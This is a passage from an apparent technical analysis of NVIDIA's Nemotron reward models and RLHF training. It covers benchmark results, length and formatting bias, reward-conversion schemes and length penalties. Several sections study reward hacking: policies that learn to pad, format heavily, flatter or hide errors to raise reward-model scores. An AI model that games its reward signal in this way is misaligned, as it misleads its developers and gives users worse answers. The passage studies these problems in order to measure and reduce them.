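| Bradley-Terry, all HelpSteer3 subsets | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Generative, all HelpSteer3 subsets | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, multilingual only | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model | 76.5 | 96.9 | 81.4 | 94.4 |

Reasoning helped in mathematics and code, where the model could work out the answer, but made almost no difference on chat and safety. Developers need a reward model mainly for chat, so the overall scores exaggerate how much reasoning improves the judgements that RLHF depends on most. Even the chat score is narrow, because it depends on spotting small factual errors, and a reward model for chat also has to judge whether a story is dull or a letter is too blunt.

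### How length misleads a trained model

A Bradley-Terry model trained on 8,000 multilingual comparisons has the highest chat score in that table. Wang and colleagues traced its advantage to style by looking at the separate comparisons within RM-Bench. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which each Bradley-Terry model preferred the correct answer.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English-trained | Multilingual-trained |
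|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Concise | Verbose | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Concise | Verbose and formatted | 54.9 | 76.7 |
| Verbose | Verbose | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Verbose | Verbose and formatted | 75.8 | 79.8 |

The two models performed equally well when the answers were equally concise. Making only the wrong answer verbose, without correcting it, lowered the English model's win rate by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. The extra length alone therefore turned the English model's right verdict into a wrong one in about a quarter of all pairs. Formatting had a smaller effect, of 7.5 points for the English model and 4.0 for the multilingual model when both answers were verbose.

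Their explanation is that the multilingual annotators favoured longer answers less. A comparison of the subsets supports this:

| Training subset | Extra length of preferred answers | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The code subset, which has the largest length difference, produced the model most affected by style, and the multilingual subset, which has the smallest, produced the least affected. The two subsets are about the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the contrast. But there are only four subsets, and the multilingual one also had a different vendor, milder preferences and mostly non-English text. A preference for long answers learned from Korean conversations may not carry over fully to RM-Bench, which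 is in English.

The explanation works less well for formatting. Preferred multilingual answers had 263% more headings and 77% more bold text than rejected ones, the largest gaps of any subset, though the 7% gap in list items was the smallest. The multilingual model reacted less to formatting than the English one, even though simply learning these averages should have made it favor headings more.

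A small difference in average length, 9% or 10%, was enough to produce a strong bias. The policy trained with the English model then wrote answers more than three times as long as before.

The published scores for hard cases make it look easier than it is to tell whether written reasoning protects a reward model from this. The easy, normal and hard scores average to the overall score for the generative models but not for the Bradley-Terry models, so Wang and colleagues seem to have weighted the domains differently. The win rates by style fit the overall scores better. Averaging those win rates over the three hard settings gives 63.5% for the English Bradley-Terry model and 72.1% for the English generative model. For the multilingual models, the averages are 78.3% for Bradley-Terry and 75.1% for generative. Reasoning seems to help a model trained on labels that favour length, and to add nothing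 when the labels are already fairly neutral. The different starting models weaken this comparison too.

### Why code labels did not help with code

The model trained only on code comparisons chose correctly in 65.5% of RM-Bench's code pairs. The one trained only on STEM comparisons reached 68.5%, though the annotators of those comparisons skipped tasks that needed programming. Removing the code subset from the full data raised the code score from 66.1% to 68.4%.

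Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks and the annotators used different criteria for code. The code problems in RM-Bench come from HumanEvalPack and those in JudgeBench from LiveCodeBench, and both benchmarks test only for correctness. HelpSteer3's annotators also considered comments and coding style. Correct HumanEvalPack solutions often have no comments, so a model that learned to value comments will sometimes reject correct solutions. This explanation fits the code model's scores, which were the highest of any model's on easy cases and barely above chance on hard ones.

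On JudgeBench, the same model got 54.8% of the coding pairs right. The published percentages imply that there are only 42 such pairs, so the model got 23 right, with a margin of error of about 15 points. This result is weak evidence that code labels do harm. They may have helped on JudgeBench's general knowledge pairs, where this model scored 74.0%, the highest of all the Bradley-Terry models.

These results are not enough reason to discard the code labels. But a developer who needs a reward model that finds bugs should add pairs labeled by running the programs.

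### What the Nemotron reports show

NVIDIA's best published scores are for the Nemotron 3 Nano reward model, which it trained on HelpSteer3, the filtered arena votes and the synthetic safety pairs. According to its model card, the model scored 87.3% on RM-Bench and 87.4% on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, it scored 94.0% on easy cases and 90.5% on normal cases, where both answers are equal in style. It still scored 13 points lower, at 77.4%, on hard cases, where style favours the wrong answer. On JudgeBench, it scored above 90% in every category except general knowledge (78.6%), where reasoning helps less if the model doesn't know the facts.

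This is an improvement of 4.6 points on RM-Bench and 12.3 on JudgeBench over the generative model that Wang and colleagues trained on all of HelpSteer3. NVIDIA changed the starting model, the data and the scale of training, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much each change contributed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports steady gains during training on both benchmarks and on an internal validation set, but no comparison with a model trained without the arena votes.

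Results from a smaller NVIDIA model suggest that the votes aren't essential for a high score. Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle was trained on the yes-or-no principles that NVIDIA drew from HelpSteer3's comments. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, and in September 2025 it was the top generative reward model on both, according to NVIDIA (2025). It differs from Nano's reward model in starting model, size and training, so this isn't a controlled comparison either.

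Later releases give less evidence of what the reward model has learned. The RLHF section of *Nemotron 3 Super* gives no scores for the reward model, and neither does the reward model's card from NVIDIA. The card for Ultra's reward model mentions standard reward-model benchmarks but gives no results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reuses Nano's mix, so it provides no separate test of the votes. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA measures the policy's improvement on an internal chat benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

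The closest published evidence on arena votes alone comes from *RM-Bench*'s results for older models. These include two 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 2.5 series, one named for Chatbot Arena data from 2023 and the other for a mix of preference datasets.

| Tulu 2.5 reward model, 13 billion parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
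| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |
| Preference mix | 69.7 | 61.6 | 46.2 | 59.2 |

The arena model behaved almost like the imaginary judge that looks only at style. On hard cases, it chose the longer or better formatted wrong answer about five times in six. When the answers were equal in style, it did little better than chance.

This is a serious warning about training on raw votes, but weaker evidence about NVIDIA's mix. The votes were two years older than the 140k release, and the model trained on them was small and couldn't reason before scoring. NVIDIA also combined arena votes with HelpSteer3. Nano's 77.4% on hard cases rules out such an extreme effect in the finished model, but the votes may still have made it somewhat more sensitive to style.

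### Harder tests

As scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench approach 90%, developers need new tests. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains. The reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts are unpublished requests from WildChat users, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. However, HelpSteer3's general prompts also come from WildChat and are probably similar.

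Two of the domains test things the older benchmarks left out. One adds exact instructions that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u. The other, Ties, has tasks with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. In RLHF, an arbitrary preference between good answers pushes the policy towards one of them.

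When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge, led with 77.2%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley-Terry-style model with 27 billion parameters, followed at 76.7%. On exact instructions, Gemini scored 55.3% and most of the other leading models scored below 45%. Today's strongest models are much more capable, so these scores no longer show how well a judge can do. They still show that leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the new version than on the first RewardBench. The two sets of scores also agreed less for other developers' models than for those the benchmark's makers had trained, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old test.

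RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 mostly assume that one answer is best for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can adjust to what a particular user wants. It has 1,097 tasks, each with four generated answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a request to suit each answer and two paraphrases of that request. For a question about armed robbery, the formal, terse answer suits a request for a precise legal definition but not a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

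Across 24 reward models and set-ups, the best accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% when the model picked the best of four answers. Always preferring long or formal answers doesn't help, because each answer is the right one for a different request. The test is therefore particularly relevant to reward models that follow principles, such as those for Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra.

A generative model's accuracy depended heavily on how it gave its verdict. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model reached 66.81% in one scoring set-up, 58.23% when it ranked the answers together and 43.77% when it scored them one at a time. The last figure is below chance, probably because Zhou and Li count a tie as an error and separate scores often tie. NVIDIA's helpfulness scores would have the same problem without the ranking score to break ties. Comparing published results therefore requires checking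 how each model produced its verdicts.

### Testing on arena votes

Other tests use human preferences as the correct answer. Preference Proxy Evaluations, for example, includes a part built from arena votes. Such tests cover open-ended requests for which no one can establish a single correct answer, and they show directly whether a reward model predicts what people choose. *RewardBench 2* avoids preference labels because what people prefer is partly subjective and may not be what a developer should optimise.

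Testing a reward model trained on arena votes against other arena votes is also circular, because the voters in both sets share the same tastes. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, a program that only counted words would have scored 72% on the votes with a winner. A reward model could get a similar score in the same way, and the test would reward the bias that RM-Bench's hard cases expose.

A higher score isn't necessarily better, either. A reward model that always agreed with the experts in *Search Arena* would score 68% on the visitors' votes that the experts checked. To score 80%, a model would have to side with the visitors on some votes where the experts disagreed with them. Whether that is an improvement depends on whom the policy is meant to serve.

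HelpSteer3 has a milder version of the same problem. If NVIDIA's internal validation set comes from the training mix, rising scores on it show that the model is getting better at predicting the preferences of those annotators and voters. The same annotators also labeled both PrincipleBench, NVIDIA's test set for principles, and the training data for the principle-following models. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are valuable partly because their labels don't depend on the preferences of these annotators or voters.

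Testing the arena votes directly would require four reward models trained from the same starting point: one on HelpSteer3 alone, one on the filtered votes alone, one on both, and one on HelpSteer3 plus an equal number of new comparisons by commissioned annotators. The builder would test each model on held-out votes, held-out HelpSteer3 labels and RM-Bench's hard cases. If adding the votes improved only the score on other votes, they would mainly have taught the model what arena visitors like. If it also improved the other two scores, the case for including them would be much stronger. Comparing the third and fourth models would show whether any extra human data would have done as well.

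### A checklist for builders

1. Set aside human labels before training, and split the data by conversation. NVIDIA's method includes every pair in both orders, so a random split of the finished records would put one copy in training and the other in the test. Votes from one arena session also belong on the same side of the split. Some of the test labels should come from annotators who did not label the training data, and some should be close pairs of the kind that HelpSteer3's filter removes.

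2. Judge every pair in both orders, and count it as correct only if both verdicts are right. A model that always picks the first answer scores 50% on the usual measure and 0% on this one.

3. Compare answers with the same length and formatting, then repeat the test with the style advantage on each side. The drop between normal and hard cases is more informative than the average. For human votes, a builder can group the pairs by how much longer one answer is than the other.

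4. Give results for each language and domain, with the number of pairs. Holding out 5% of HelpSteer3's multilingual subset would yield about 400 pairs, of which about 120 would be in Chinese but only eight or nine in Indonesian. A builder who plans to serve Indonesian users would have to collect more.

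## Training a language model against the reward model

Training a policy with RLHF requires a separate reward for each answer the policy writes. NVIDIA's generative reward models judge answers in pairs, so NVIDIA has to convert the pairwise judgements into individual rewards. The conversion method affects how much compute training takes and which behaviours the policy learns.

### From pairs to one reward per answer

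In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts in every training step. NVIDIA arranges each prompt's answers in a circle, and the reward model compares each answer with the next one and the last with the first. This takes 16 judgements per prompt, whereas judging all possible pairs would take 120. The total per step is 2,048 judgements instead of 15,360. Each answer appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two scores.

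The scores are normally the helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. If both answers in a pair get the same helpfulness score $s$, NVIDIA uses the ranking score $r$ to separate them:

$$s_{\text{first}} = s + (3.5 - r), \qquad s_{\text{second}} = s + (r - 3.5)$$

The number 3.5 is the midpoint of the ranking scale. If both answers get a helpfulness score of 3 and the ranking score is 2, the first answer ends up with 4.5 and the second with 1.5. This three-point gap is larger than the gap between two answers with helpfulness scores of 4 and 2. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, equally helpful answers should differ only slightly, so their ranking score should be 3 or 4, which produces a one-point gap. If the reward model gives a tied pair a 2 or 5 instead, the tiebreak triples that gap.

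A circle of four answers shows how this can affect the result:

| Pair | Helpfulness scores | Ranking score | Scores after the tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4, 3 | 3 | 4, 3 |
| B and C | 3, 3 | 5 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| C and D | 4, 2 | 2 | 4, 2 |
| D and A | 2, 4 | 5 | 2, 4 |

The base rewards are 4 for A, 2.25 for B, 4.25 for C and 2 for D. C ranks above A, although A's helpfulness scores were 4 and 4 and C's were 3 and 4. The reward model never compared A and C directly.

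The circle does handle position bias well. Suppose all 16 answers are equally good and the reward model always ranks the first of two tied answers slightly higher. Each answer then gains half a point in one comparison and loses half a point in the other, so the bias cancels.

Rewards based on two judgements per answer still depend a lot on chance. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes another policy that NVIDIA built on the same pretrained model as Nano, using the same reward data. Its developers compared all 120 pairs of answers to get more reliable rewards. This requires 7.5 times as many judgements and puts each answer in 15 comparisons, which would reduce random error by a factor of about 2.7 if the errors were independent. The developers don't report a comparison of the two designs.

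### Keeping answers and reasoning short

When NVIDIA trained Nano with the base reward alone, the policy's output quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which comes before its answer and isn't passed to the reward model. NVIDIA therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking and compares it to how models learn to reason for longer on mathematics problems. The reward model can't have rewarded long reasoning directly, but GRPO reinforces every token of a successful output, including reasoning that contributed nothing. Most chat prompts don't need much reasoning, so NVIDIA added a length adjustment to save computation.

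The adjustment compares the 16 outputs for one prompt with each other. For an answer of length $\ell_i$, NVIDIA calculates

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

subtracts the group's average $w$, and multiplies the result by 0.5. With three answers of 200, 400 and 600 tokens, $w$ is 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average is 0.5. The answers therefore receive +0.25, 0 and −0.25. NVIDIA makes the same calculation separately for the length of the reasoning.

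The shortest answer also gets a bonus of 0.5, but only if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. In the example, a good 200-token answer would gain 0.75 in total, and a poor one only 0.25. The output with the shortest reasoning can get another 0.5 under the same condition. Without this condition, the policy could get the bonus by writing one useless sentence.

Because the adjustment is relative, a question that needs a long answer doesn't put the policy at a disadvantage. Answers of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens also receive +0.25, 0 and −0.25. But so do answers of 400, 401 and 402 tokens, even though the difference in length is trivial. Conversely, one unusually long answer shrinks the differences in reward between the others. If a fourth answer of 10,000 tokens joins the original three, the difference between the 200-token and 600-token answers falls from 0.5 to about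 0.02.

Together, the length terms can outweigh a real difference in quality. An output that just reaches the 80th percentile and has both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer gains two points on one that is longest in both, so it could overtake the longer output even if that output's base reward was almost two points higher.

NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. That figure covers the whole output, so most of the reduction may have been in the reasoning, which had accounted for most of the growth. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* keeps both the adjustment and the bonus.

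### What policies learned from the HelpSteer3 reward models

In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues showed how much a policy can exploit a reward model's preference for length. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately against each of three Bradley-Terry reward models. Two were trained on HelpSteer3, one on the English subsets and the other on the multilingual subset. The third was an older NVIDIA model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

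The policies were tested on three sets of chat prompts: MT Bench, Arena Hard and WildBench. The last three columns describe the policies' answers on Arena Hard.

| Reward model used in training | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | Characters | Headings | Bold phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| English | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 |
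| Multilingual | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 |

The English reward model produced the best policy on all three benchmarks, and that policy also scored higher than the versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested. The multilingual reward model produced the weakest of the three trained policies, although it had scored highest on RM-Bench. The older reward model had the lowest scores on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, yet its policy came second.

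One explanation is that the chat benchmarks and RM-Bench treat style in opposite ways. Language models grade the chat benchmarks, and such judges have tended to favour long answers. A policy that learns to write long, heavily formatted answers can therefore score higher with both the reward model and the benchmark's judge without giving better information. RM-Bench's hard cases penalise a reward model for preferring such answers. If the judge and the reward model share stylistic preferences, a rise from 62.4 to 87.0 partly measures how well the policy has learned to match them.

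But length can't explain everything. Training against the older reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 18.3 points while answers grew by only 18%. Formatting may have helped, since the number of bold phrases more than doubled, but much of the gain could reflect better answers. Training against the English reward model added another 6.3 points, but the answers were almost three times as long as with the older model, so it is less clear that the extra gain reflects better answers. The multilingual policy may also have done worse because it was trained on multilingual prompts but tested mostly in English. Wang and colleagues trained each policy on the prompts from its reward model's training set.

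The published examples include a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The policy trained with the English reward model explains the notation, writes a tune called "Misty Morn", comments on it line by line, recommends software and ends with five tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that this detail could help a beginner, who can skip whatever they don't need, and that many of the general annotators may have been beginners on such topics. The extra text also leaves more room for mistakes, such as calling the last note a whole note when the answer's own settings make it a half note. The multilingual policy's answer is short, but the tune itself has an error, since it declares four beats to a bar and most bars have only three. A judge may therefore have good reasons besides length to prefer the long answer.

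The multilingual reward model was the least sensitive to style, but the policy trained against it still used twice as many headings on Arena Hard, though less bold text and fewer lists. Wang and colleagues think the extra headings probably come from the large gap in heading use between preferred and rejected multilingual answers in the training data. They advise people who build preference datasets to check for such differences before training.

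### Why stronger policies find more weaknesses

A small systematic error in the reward model can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose all 16 answers to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model adds half a point to the four that end with an offer of further help. GRPO then gives those four an advantage of 1.73 and the other twelve −0.58. A bonus of a tenth of a point would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but this error pushes the policy toward offering further help every time.

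This may be one reason exploitation gets worse as policies improve. If most of a strong policy's answers are good, the real differences between them are small, so the reward model's errors account for more of the difference in reward. A strong policy can also produce mistaken arguments whose errors are hard to spot.

NVIDIA reports this trend in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, particularly with smaller or weaker reward models. Reasoning before scoring helped, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA doesn't describe these cases or say how often they occurred, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy learned to flatter, pad its answers or hide errors.

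NVIDIA responded with a larger reward model, more training data and principles that its developers could change between rounds of policy training. The developers chose what to correct by testing the policy on internal chat benchmarks, so this approach can correct only problems that the benchmarks reveal. For example, if the reward model and a benchmark's judge both give higher scores to a confident tone, a policy that has learned to sound overconfident will score well on both.

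Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes an RLHF stage of only about 30 steps, with a penalty for drifting. Its stated purpose is to preserve the policy's other skills, but it also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model.

### Do generative reward models resist exploitation better?

NVIDIA expects generative reward models to be harder to exploit than Bradley-Terry models. *RRC*, a paper from outside the company, trained both kinds of model on HelpSteer3 and used each to train the same policies. Its results suggest that how developers turn judgements into rewards can matter more than which kind of model they choose.

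The probability of the generative model's verdict had worked poorly as a reward, so the researchers replaced it with a count of wins. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the generative model compares them with each other, and each answer earns 0.1 for every other answer it beats. If the generative model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a correction step resolves the contradiction by giving more weight to verdicts that the model repeats consistently.

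A variant compares each answer with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, written by a separate model. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering and was trained with reward models of the same size. AlpacaEval 2 is another set of chat prompts, and MMLU-Redux tests knowledge.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux |
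|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Generative, wins against other answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

With rewards based on probabilities, the generative model did better than the Bradley-Terry model on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on WildBench. It did clearly better on all four tests when rewards were based on counting wins. Taking a majority vote over eight judgements of each pair raised the anchor method's AlpacaEval 2 score further, to 41.3. The general pattern was the same with 3-billion-parameter reward models and with a Qwen2.5 policy in place of Llama.

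This is good evidence that a generative model can provide a better reward, but only indirect evidence that it resists exploitation. The researchers saved the policy every 100 steps and reported the best version on a validation set, so a policy that started to exploit the reward model late in training could still score well. Language models also judged the chat benchmarks, though AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length, so longer answers are less likely to explain the gain there. The MMLU-Redux scores are a further hint of resistance to exploitation, because both older kinds of reward lowered the policy's knowledge score by three or four points, while counting wins roughly preserved it. However, the policy without reasoning had no such loss.

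A direct test would be to train one policy against each kind of reward model and have people rate the answers throughout training. If the reward kept rising after people's ratings had stopped improving, the policy would be exploiting the reward model. Comparing when this happened for each policy would show which reward model was more resistant to exploitation.

NVIDIA uses written scores instead of probabilities. Counting wins in its case would avoid the oversized gaps that the tiebreak can create, but would discard information about how much better one answer is than another. An answer that narrowly beats its rival would get the same reward as one that is far better, unless comparisons with other answers reveal the difference.

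### Training only the reasoning mode

Many current models can answer with or without reasoning first. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* tried RLHF in both modes and found that training converged better and benchmark scores rose slightly. But the policy became much worse at following exact instructions, and the gains from earlier training on checkable instructions could not be fully recovered. The paper therefore used RLHF only in the reasoning mode.

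The team also placed instruction-following training before RLHF. Training on exact rules, such as a 200-word limit, could make the policy's chat answers less appealing, while RLHF in the reasoning mode had little effect on instruction following. Running RLHF afterward let the team restore chat quality without losing much of the earlier progress.

In a separate comparison, 100 steps of RLHF raised the policy's score on Arena Hard v2's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 81.7, and its score on creative writing from 40.6 to 68.6. After 160 steps, the scores were 80.7 and 71.2. On-policy distillation gave similar or better scores, 85.5 and 71.0, after 52 steps. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes an answer and a teacher model rates how likely each token is, which gives much more detailed feedback than one reward for the whole answer.

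The result doesn't show that distillation can replace the reward model, because one of the teachers had itself been trained with RLHF. For Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA likewise trained a chat specialist with the reward model, then distilled it and other specialists into the final model. If the specialist has learned to exploit the reward model, distillation can pass that behavior on to the final model.

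### Comparing every answer with a fixed one

For the chat specialist in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA replaced the circle with a fixed opponent. The reward model compares each of the policy's answers with one answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. This requires one judgement per answer, the same as the circle. In the four-answer example, A and C would be compared with the same opponent, so C could no longer rank above A just because it had a weaker neighbour.

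*RRC* argues that fixed opponents also make training more stable. When a policy's answers are compared with each other, an answer of the same quality wins less often as the policy improves, because the other answers get better. This matters less with GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes any change that affects all the answers equally. In the paper's results, fixed opponents worked slightly better than comparisons among the policy's own answers in some settings and slightly worse in others.

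Using anchors didn't reduce the number of judgements in that set-up either. Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 judgements, while comparing the eight answers with each other takes at most 28. NVIDIA avoids the extra judgements by using a single reference, but if that reference contains an error that the reward model fails to detect, the model may give lower scores to correct answers that disagree with the reference.

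A fixed opponent can also become too easy. Once the policy beats it every time, a simple count of wins gives every answer the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal. NVIDIA's written scores reduce this problem because two answers that both beat Gemma's can still get different scores. Averaging the scores for separate criteria, as NVIDIA also did for this specialist, allows even smaller differences between rewards. Developers could still need a stronger opponent as the policy improves.

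NVIDIA combined this RLHF with training that rewards the policy for declining to answer when it is unsure. This may counteract one of the biases in arena votes, since Li and colleagues found that voters disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits.

NVIDIA then tested the finished Nemotron 3.5 Super on an internal chat benchmark of 3,713 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the model's answers with answers from earlier human-preference battles, judging each pair in both orders, with a correction for length. Arena's human voters also rated the model, but those ratings are preliminary and come from only 2,328 votes.

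| Model | Win rate on NVIDIA's benchmark | Arena rating, unadjusted | Arena rating with style control | Arena rating with factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 52.7% | 1413 ± 12 | 1420 ± 12 | 1441 ± 20 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 34.3% | 1445 ± 7 | 1426 ± 7 | 1386 ± 12 |

On NVIDIA's benchmark, Super, the newer model, is far ahead of Ultra. Human voters preferred Ultra by 32 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. With style control the two are level, which suggests that much of Ultra's lead came from length and formatting. With the factuality adjustment, Super is ahead. The models differ in size and in most of their training, so we can't tell from these ratings how much the new reward model or the fixed opponent contributed. However, an automatic judge's results can differ sharply from human votes even after a correction for length.
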